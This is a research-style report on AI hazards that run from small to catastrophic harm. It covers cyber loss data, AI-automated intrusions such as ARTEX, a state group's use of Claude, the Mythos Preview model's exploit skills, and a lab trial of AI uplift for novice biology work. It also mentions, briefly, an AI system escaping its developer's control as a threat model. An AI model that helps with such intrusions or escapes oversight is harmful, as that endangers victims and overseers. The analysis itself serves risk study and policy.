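# Risks that run from present harms to catastrophe, and what they imply for setting priorities

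## Near-term harm, catastrophe, and hazards that span both

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause many small harms. Criminals use them to write scam emails and malicious code, and propagandists use them to produce false news. Researchers and governments also worry that AI could contribute to disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack that cuts off a country's electricity. People usually discuss the two groups of problems separately, but some hazards seem to belong to both. A continuum risk is a hazard that produces harms ranging from everyday incidents to catastrophe through related causes. The main candidates are AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological misuse and mass persuasion.

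If a hazard ranges from small incidents to catastrophes, the small incidents may be evidence about the large ones, and a defence against the small ones may also help against the large. Either inference can be wrong, and how far they hold affects how a society should divide its effort between present harms and possible catastrophes.

### How AI risks came to be sorted by time

During the 2010s, writers on the ethics and governance of AI often divided their subject into near-term and long-term issues. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers used these labels. Near-term issues typically included data privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes, while long-term issues typically concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning future systems that match or surpass people across a broad range of tasks. The labels also came to mark two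 communities, which the researcher Seth Baum named "presentists" and "futurists". The two were often hostile to each other. Some presentists called talk of catastrophe a distraction, and some futurists replied that the problems they worked on mattered far more than any others.

Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that researchers had different priorities. Their complaint was that a label about time bundled together several separate choices. They identified four dimensions:

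- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of all sizes or to give priority to very large ones.

Each distinction is a matter of degree, and a problem can sit at the "near" end of one and the "far" end of another. A biased algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations, which makes it a current capability with a long-run impact. Labeling problems as either near-term or long-term hides such cases, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers had neglected them for that reason. It also causes misunderstanding. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about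 superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out that his case did not depend on the date.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that much of the quarrel came from a tension between certainty and extremity. The larger the harms someone wants to work on, the more speculation they usually have to accept. Continuum risks are attractive because they seem to ease this trade-off, since their smaller harms are already documented and their largest would be extreme. However, evidence about the smaller harms may not reveal much about the extreme ones.

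Later work has also questioned the division. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and concluded that the dichotomy may oversimplify the field. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and researchers with short and long horizons used some of the same ideas, such as resistance to inputs crafted to cause errors. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the debate about catastrophe takes place, so the review represents journal research better than it represents that debate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argued that the field should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and that work on bias or privacy is continuous with work on catastrophe. Their proposal concerns how to organise research, and could be a good one even if no single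 hazard ran from small harms to large.

California lawmakers kept near-term harm and catastrophe separate when they enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### Three meanings of "continuous"

Calling a risk continuous may mean that its events occur at every size, that the same causes produce small and large events, or that the capability behind it grows gradually. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

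Cyber losses vary widely in size, but that range doesn't show that the events share a cause or that anyone's skills grew gradually. The dataset behind *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) holds more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, with losses that range from modest to rare and severe. "Cyber event" is a wide category, however. The insurance-data firm Verisk, in its 2018 guide *PCS Global Cyber*, listed the loss of printed records alongside extortion and attacks on networks. A collection that broad could include unrelated events of every size, since the loss of printed records can't develop into a self-spreading program.

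Contagious disease shows how small and large harms can share a cause even when medium-sized ones are rare. If each infected person infects three others on average, in a population with no immunity and no countermeasures, a release of the pathogen will usually either die out after a handful of cases or infect a large part of the population. Transmission from person to person drives both outcomes, but outbreaks of intermediate size are rare. The ability to make such a pathogen might also arrive in one step, with the discovery of a single method.

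A capability can grow gradually without causing gradually larger harms. A state that enriches uranium gets a little closer to a bomb each month, but it does not set off small nuclear explosions along the way. Accidents at the plant, such as chemical leaks, have different causes from a nuclear strike.

The definition of continuum risk requires that harms occur across a full range of sizes and that they share causes. It does not require that capability grow gradually, although the three claims often appear together in arguments. Each claim supports a different conclusion. If harms occur across a full range of sizes, statisticians have data to extrapolate from. If those harms share causes, defenders have reason to expect that one measure will work at several scales. If capability grows gradually, governments have time to react.

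"Related causes" is also a weaker claim than "identical causes", and the difference matters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) aims to describe how small-scale examples of each risk might escalate. Its discussion of malicious use opens with the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic chemical on several trains, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, so the motive for a far larger attack was already present, but the mechanism was missing because a chemical agent does not copy itself as a virus does. Moving from one to the other takes different skills and materials.

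### Neighbouring kinds of risk

Several other ideas connect present harms to catastrophe, and writers often conflate them with continuum risk. The closest to it is accumulative risk, the risk that many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) developed this idea as an alternative to the usual picture, in which a very capable AI system destroys or permanently cripples civilisation in one abrupt episode. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.) The philosopher Toby Ord had written that he took catastrophe in the usual sense, "as a single decisive event". In the slower route Kasirzadeh described, a disturbance starts in one place and spreads through connected economic, political and military systems, while feedback amplifies it. Repeated disturbances weaken the systems' ability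 to recover, until a modest shock pushes them past a critical point and they collapse.

Her illustration is set in an imagined 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use insecure household devices to strike power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these developments ends civilisation by itself, but together they leave it unable to withstand another shock. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how catastrophe could come about but not how probable it is.

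Catastrophe in a continuum risk comes from one enormous event, whereas in an accumulative risk it can come from many events that are each small. An analyst who watches only for a giant event would miss an accumulative risk of this kind.

A present harm can also be a risk factor, making some other catastrophe more likely without growing into one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the term from Ord, for a situation that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the ability to respond to one, without necessarily being one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use or develop weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesized that existing AI could play a similar part. For instance, a perceived AI race between states could discourage cooperation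 and make armed conflict more likely. They mapped the causal links but did not estimate how strong each one was.

Some hazards have no small version. In the abrupt scenario that Kasirzadeh contrasts with her own, a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. Bostrom's example is a machine that converts everything, including people, into paperclips. Today's systems do not carry out smaller takeovers that kill a few people each. A failed attempt by an AI system to escape its developer's control would be a precursor, but if it harmed nobody, there would be no record of small losses from which to extrapolate.

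One activity can fall under several of these headings. A single disinformation campaign might bring an authoritarian government to power, which would put it at the large end of a continuum. Thousands of minor campaigns might slowly destroy trust in elections. The same distrust might lead people to refuse a vaccine in a pandemic that had nothing to do with AI. Each path needs its own evidence, and counting disinformation incidents would not be enough to distinguish them.

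### Where catastrophe begins

So far "catastrophe" has meant something very large, but there is no agreed threshold, and insurers set theirs low. According to *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), they use the word for a widespread event with a significant effect on their market, and about 70 property catastrophes occur each year in the United States alone, most of them fairly small. Verisk set a threshold for cyber catastrophes in its 2018 guide, and PERILS, an industry loss-reporting service, publishes an index of large cyber events in the United States. Both count only events in which more than one insurer and more than one policyholder suffer losses.

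The usual threshold for a cyber catastrophe is $1 billion in losses. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected 24 major cyber events since 1998 and chose a threshold of $800 million, because $1 billion would have excluded two of them. He conceded that any such choice becomes "seemingly arbitrary". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes its benchmark from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion.

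Forecasters of AI risk use much higher thresholds for catastrophe. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports expert forecasts of human-caused epidemics, whether or not AI is involved. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a similar question, with a monetary threshold added, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The highest death toll in the table below comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey in which 272 experts answered anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons. They gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of crossing that threshold within five years.

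| Source of the line | Harm to people | Financial loss | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | none | $250 million, insured | more than one insurer and one policyholder |
| PERILS | none | $500 million, insured | the same, US cyber market only |
| Johansmeyer | none | $800 million, whole economy | a significant number of victims |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in property | a single incident of a listed type |
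| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | 100,000 deaths | none | an epidemic that people cause |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | a disease outbreak that people cause |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |

Not everyone in the table uses the word "catastrophe", but each used their figure as the threshold for which events count. Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier forecasting tournament that set the threshold for a catastrophe higher than the Delphi study did, at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity.

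Two events show how much the choice of threshold matters. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through company networks in 2017, at $10 billion. That exceeds every insurance threshold and the dollar threshold in SB 53, but is a tenth of the Delphi threshold. The Tokyo attack exceeded SB 53's casualty threshold more than a hundredfold because that threshold includes serious injuries, but its death toll was several thousand times smaller than the forecasters' threshold.

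The thresholds also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. Dividing the Forecasting Research Institute's $1 trillion by its 100,000 deaths gives $10 million per death, while the same calculation for the Delphi survey gives $100,000. The survey's threshold for a purely financial disaster is therefore far lower, relative to its threshold for deaths, than the institute's. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that some experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to quantify.

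Legal definitions add conditions about how the harm comes about. The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers harm from a single incident in which an advanced AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A $5 billion cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely directed an AI tool would seem to fall outside this definition. Mass persuasion is not on the list, and the words "single incident" exclude accumulative risk. The numerical threshold also changed during drafting, as an earlier version analysed by a California State Assembly committee set it at more than 100 people.

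### Tail, exceedance probability and expected loss

An analyst can estimate the chance of harm at several different sizes instead of arguing over which events count as catastrophes. The exceedance probability for a given size is the chance that an event is larger than that. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the rare and very large outcomes lie. Expected loss is the average loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. In an everyday example from Kasirzadeh, if an AI system gives incorrect medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

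Now take an invented hazard that causes exactly one event a year.

| Size of the loss | Chance in any year | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | $0.9 million |
| $100 million | 9% | $9 million |
| $10 billion | 0.9% | $90 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1,000 million |

The chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1% (the sum of the bottom two rows), and the chance of a loss above $100 billion is 0.1%. Two experts who agreed on every number in the table could therefore report chances of "catastrophe" that differ tenfold, because one used a threshold near the insurers' and the other used the Delphi survey's.

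Which of two groups is more worried about a hazard can depend on how many deaths the question specifies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, specialists in biological risk expected more uses of bioweapons that kill at least 1,000 people than superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) did. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the specialists expected fewer uses that kill at least 100,000 people than the superforecasters did.

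The expected loss in the table is about $1.1 billion a year, and roughly nine tenths of it comes from the bottom row. The sizes and chances follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. The average does not soon show up in the accounts, as it does in the medical case, where consultations happen by the thousand. In nine years out of ten the loss is $1 million, and the chance of going 30 years without a trillion-dollar event is 97%. Someone who estimated the hazard from a 30-year record would probably have seen none of the events that make up most of the expected loss. They also could not tell from the record whether the true chance of the largest event was 0.1% or half that, a difference of about $500 million a year in expected loss.

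## Cyberattacks: from one victim to many at once

Cyberattacks have the longest record of losses of the three main continuum risks. Most attacks harm a single organisation. An attack can do a hundred or a thousand times more damage only if something connects its victims, such as a shared supplier or a flaw that lets a program copy itself from one company to the next.

### One organisation

Ordinary attacks rarely need new technical methods. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, quoted a security executive who thought hackers had breached FIFA, football's governing body, simply by pretending to be an employee. Other criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files or steal data, then demand payment.

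The insurer Travelers counted 7,561 organisations on criminals' leak sites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier, although these sites mostly list victims who refused to pay. But US state agencies and the federal health department published 16% fewer data-breach reports in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and only 21 states publish such reports. These counts are too incomplete to show how fast everyday cybercrime is growing overall.

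A single attack can still be expensive. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack* that the company expects to lose €200–250 million in fourth-quarter sales because of an attack in October 2026. The loss to the economy is probably smaller, since many of the company's customers could shop elsewhere. An attacker who wants to do more damage can repeat the attack on other companies, but each new victim takes more work.

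### One supplier, many customers

Breaking into a supplier saves much of that work. In 2023 attackers stole data from many organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. In 2024 an attack disabled Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, and another hit CDK Global, which sells software to American car dealerships. The CDK outage lasted about three weeks and cost the industry around $1 billion, according to an estimate by the research firm Anderson Economic Group, reported by TechEconomy.

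The total loss depends on both the number of customers and how badly each one needs the supplier. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, fitted a power law to insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and ranked events by number of insured victims. The CDK attack came only seventh, and three events with more victims caused losses too small to count as catastrophes. Dealerships presumably lost so much because they had to manage without the software for weeks.

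The reach of an attack is also easy to exaggerate. In April 2026 hackers breached Canvas, a teaching platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions, and claimed to have data on 275 million people. Stevenson noted that public filings confirmed about 18,400. Estimates of losses from MOVEit ran as high as $15.8 billion because analysts multiplied the number of stolen records by a standard cost of $165 each. Johansmeyer tested that method on one victim, a reinsurer, and got a loss equal to nearly 80% of its yearly premiums. He then asked several insurers, and all of them put the total for MOVEit below $1 billion.

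### Faulty updates and self-spreading programs

A supplier that can change the software on its customers' computers can stop all those computers within hours. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a defective update that disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare systems. Fortune (2024) reported that no attacker was involved. Security software has deep access to the operating system, so a fault in it can disable the whole machine. CrowdStrike found the fault and issued a fix the same day. An attacker who gained control of such an update could cause the same failure on purpose, and would try to obstruct the repair.

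An attack through a supplier normally harms only that supplier's customers and the people who rely on them. A self-spreading program can reach any computer with the flaw it exploits, including those of companies its makers never chose to target, without further work for each victim. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread this way in 2017, and NotPetya reached at least 65 countries. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers, which Henderson and colleagues cite as an example of feedback that limits losses.

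The table gives the loss that Johansmeyer chose for each event beside the range of published estimates, in dollars of the time.

| Event | Year | Route to many victims | Chosen loss | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | 2004 | self-spreading program | $38 billion | $4–38.5 billion |
| WannaCry | 2017 | self-spreading program | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | self-spreading program | $10 billion | $3–57 billion |
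| MOVEit | 2023 | shared supplier | $1 billion | $1–15.8 billion |
| Change Healthcare | 2024 | shared supplier | $1.6 billion | $1.35–1.6 billion |
| CDK Global | 2024 | shared supplier | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | faulty update | $1.7 billion | $1–5.4 billion |

The narrow range for Change Healthcare is not necessarily reliable. It comes from an April 2024 article about what the attack would cost UnitedHealth, the company's owner, and leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that went without payment.

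### Power, water and hospitals

The events in the table mostly cost money. To kill or injure large numbers of people, an attack would have to interrupt an essential service for longer than people can cope without it. The attacker would need access to the systems that run physical equipment, usually at many sites, and some way to delay recovery. Hospitals are the most exposed, since even a short interruption can harm patients. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) reports that cyber incidents, software bugs and maintenance failures disrupted American hospitals, airlines, banks and universities in mid-November 2026, but that investigators had identified no common campaign.

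None of Johansmeyer's 24 events was a long blackout or a failure of the water supply, so loss figures for such attacks come from hypothetical scenarios. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, commissioned two. In the first, from 2015, an attack blacks out the northeastern United States, at an estimated cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In the second, from 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs an estimated $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer found it hard to put much trust in either estimate, because both extrapolate a long way from little data.

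The first scenario can be compared with one real event, an accidental blackout in the same region in 2003. It caused direct losses of about $10.7 billion in today's money, according to CFi.CN's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026), a Chinese summary of research by Anderson Economic Group. Even the low end of the Lloyd's range is more than 20 times higher. To cause losses that large, an attack would have to keep the power off for much longer than in 2003 or do lasting damage to equipment, and no attack in the dataset did either.

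### Losses since 1998

Losses from cyber catastrophes have fallen in Johansmeyer's record, although many people expect these events to become more severe as economies depend more on computers. His 24 events cost about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, and 82% of that came from 1998 to 2004. No event since 2009 has reached the dataset's average of $14.8 billion. All 24 events together cost only slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024.

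The early figures are weak. Johansmeyer worked from 93 estimates in 20 sources, and several of the most used sources were popular lists of the worst viruses in history. Four early programs (SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen) account for just over $200 billion, more than half of the total. To choose a figure for each, he relied on Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. Some recent figures are probably too low instead, as the one for Change Healthcare is.

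Even so, the loss figures for 1998 to 2004 would have to be some 13 times too high to erase the decline. Losses averaged about $42 billion a year in that period and about $3 billion a year over the following two decades.

Johansmeyer attributes the decline to a more mature approach to security. Criminals may also have learned that extorting chosen victims pays better than releasing a program that spreads everywhere. If so, large outbreaks became rarer because few people wanted to cause them, but a state at war might. The dataset isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

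The way large cyber events happen has changed. Self-spreading programs caused most of the early losses, but the four events of 2023 and 2024, which followed five years without a catastrophe, all came through a shared supplier or its update. In an earlier analysis for The Loop, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer described events as becoming more frequent but less severe.

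The record is therefore good evidence that digitisation does not automatically make each catastrophe costlier. It is much weaker evidence about the largest possible loss, because a record of less than 30 years can easily miss the rarest events. The data also stop in 2024, before attackers began to use AI to run whole intrusions.

### What AI changes

AI affects at least four things that shape this record: the cost of each attack, how many people can carry one out, how fast an attack moves, and how fast defenders find and repair flaws. Lower costs and more attackers should mainly make attacks more common. If AI made attacks ten times as common but left the mix of sizes unchanged, the probability of a loss above some very large, rarely reached size would also rise roughly tenfold. Faster attacks could change the mix of sizes, because people limit an outbreak by noticing it and reacting, and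 they would have less time to do so.

Documented cases of AI-driven cyberattacks have accumulated since late 2025. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, had treated such attacks as largely hypothetical. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the 2026 edition described real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by states.

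In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that uses a language model to automate several stages of a break-in, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). The full alert, in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), bears on three of the four inputs. People with minimal expertise could use ARTEX against several targets at once, and some intrusions took under three hours from first targeting to high-level access. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate, so the withdrawal did little to reduce the number of able attackers.

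The FBI's second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came on 5 December and describes AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. A presidential order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The same week, the federal cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

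The known ARTEX cases belong on the lower steps of the scale. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. That attack went through a shared supplier, but the FBI did not say how many of the attempts succeeded. Specialists told Stevenson that AI was making familiar techniques cheaper and quicker but had not created a new class of intrusion.

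### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A model that finds and exploits new flaws could do more than speed up familiar attacks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk that required urgent action.

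Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assembled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The paper separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw and developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the earlier dispute arose because some testers had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which performed much like GPT-5.5.

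Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its advantage seemed to be that it was better at judging which flaws were serious and raised fewer false alarms, which saves defenders' time.

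A model that is good at exploiting software vulnerabilities may still be unable to take down a well-defended power company. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn noted, the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

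### Faster repair and its cost

Epoch AI expected that if abilities like these became widely available, software owners would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That pressure is already visible in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which gained 246 entries in the first nine months of 2026, one more than in all of 2025.

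Hurried repairs also cause failures. In the same November week as the hospital disruptions, Microsoft's email and office services failed, American aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence connected these outages to ARTEX. Experts thought the likely cause was companies' efforts to patch flaws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also traced some of the failures to fixes for flaws that AI had uncovered.

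CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reported Anderson Economic Group's estimate that the cost to the United States was more than $6 billion. According to the CFi.CN summary, the Microsoft outage alone affected about 420 million people and cost roughly $7 billion worldwide. If that is right, it cost more than any event in Johansmeyer's record since NotPetya, though his own estimate might have been lower, as it was for CrowdStrike. Quick repairs give attackers less time to use a flaw but leave less time to test an update before it reaches millions of machines.

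## Biological misuse: from failed attempts to an epidemic

There are far fewer recorded biological attacks than cyberattacks. A few made people ill and others failed, but no group outside government is known to have deliberately started an epidemic. AI might change this by helping more people with difficult laboratory work, and researchers have begun to measure how much it helps.

### The record of attacks

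Most reported biological incidents are hoaxes or false alarms. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Over the following months the authorities dealt with thousands of reports of suspicious powder, nearly all of it harmless. Police have stopped some real plots early. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne whose online purchases had attracted attention. He had made ricin, a plant poison.

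The 2001 letters infected 22 people and killed five. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. An earlier attack, in 1984, gave 751 people food poisoning but killed no one. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had put salmonella bacteria in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, as part of a plan to keep voters at home during a county election.

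Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. It had money, trained scientists and several years to work. Its members released what they hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, but there is no record of anyone falling ill. Their anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines.

The forecasters' threshold of 100,000 deaths is 20,000 times the death toll of the anthrax letters, and no known attack by an individual or private group has come near it. Governments have done far more harm than individuals or private groups. Japanese army units spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and estimates of the dead run from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The 1977 influenza pandemic may have started by accident. Its strain was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so many virologists suspect that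 it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Small attacks are rare partly because attackers gain little from them. Ransomware makes money, but spreading a disease usually doesn't, and someone who wants to hurt a few people can find easier weapons. Some attempts also go unnoticed, so the record is probably missing a number of failures. Health officials in Oregon first blamed restaurant workers for the outbreak, and the Japanese police learned of Aum's anthrax releases only after arresting its members in 1995.

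Most of these attackers used toxins or bacteria that rarely or never spread from person to person. They used what they could obtain, and many had limited aims that an epidemic would not have served. Rajneesh's followers wanted to win an election in the county where they lived, and a contagious disease could have reached their own commune.

This weakens the case for treating biological misuse as a continuum risk. An anthrax letter can't grow into an epidemic, however skilled the sender, because its victims don't infect anyone else. Small and large attacks mainly share the earlier steps of intending harm, obtaining and handling a dangerous organism, and avoiding being caught.

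### What has kept attacks rare

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain from intention to plan to living organism to release. The four barriers along this chain are intent, practical skill, operations and detection.

Few people want to cause mass death, and even fewer also have the ability to do it. Aum had the intent, but its scientists failed. The sender of the anthrax letters evidently had the skill, but some of the letters told recipients to take penicillin, which suggests he was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

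Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that such work requires. An attacker also needs money, equipment and a means of release, and has to keep the work secret for months.

Biological weapons are hard to develop in secret because suppliers, colleagues, police and now AI companies may notice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked researchers whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and notes that no law required Anthropic to act. Companies have no similar way to see what people do with models they download and run on their own machines.

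An attempt must get past all four barriers, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each chance is one in five, so that one attempt in 625 succeeds. An AI system that doubled the chance at one barrier would raise this to about one in 312, and a system that doubled it at all four would raise it to about one in 39. AI might also enlarge the group of people with the necessary skill. If that group grew from 30,000 to several million, it would be more likely to include someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

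### The Active Site trial

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's success at a task. Early studies measured it by grading written plans for an attack. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four of these studies and found that none had shown a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. They concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. But a plan is only an early step in an attack, and none of the four studies tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

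In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI.

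The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, measuring RNA and producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, a model of how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic code. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions. The participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The graders did not know who had used AI.

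| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet plus AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if AI made no difference. The core sequence showed no significant effect by the usual standard of 0.05. The last row meets that standard, but it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and is one of many comparisons.

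The AI group did tend to get further. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the internet group for 21 of them. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

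The trial's main weakness is that only nine people finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected much higher rates than occurred. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

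The design also made the work easier than a real attempt would be, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. On the other hand, the AI group could use AI only during sessions, and some members barely used it. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

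Most of the trial used models released before July 2025, which the companies have since replaced several times. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November 2026 reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Nobody tested the better advice in a laboratory, but the reanalysis suggests that part of what held the novices back in 2025 has since weakened.

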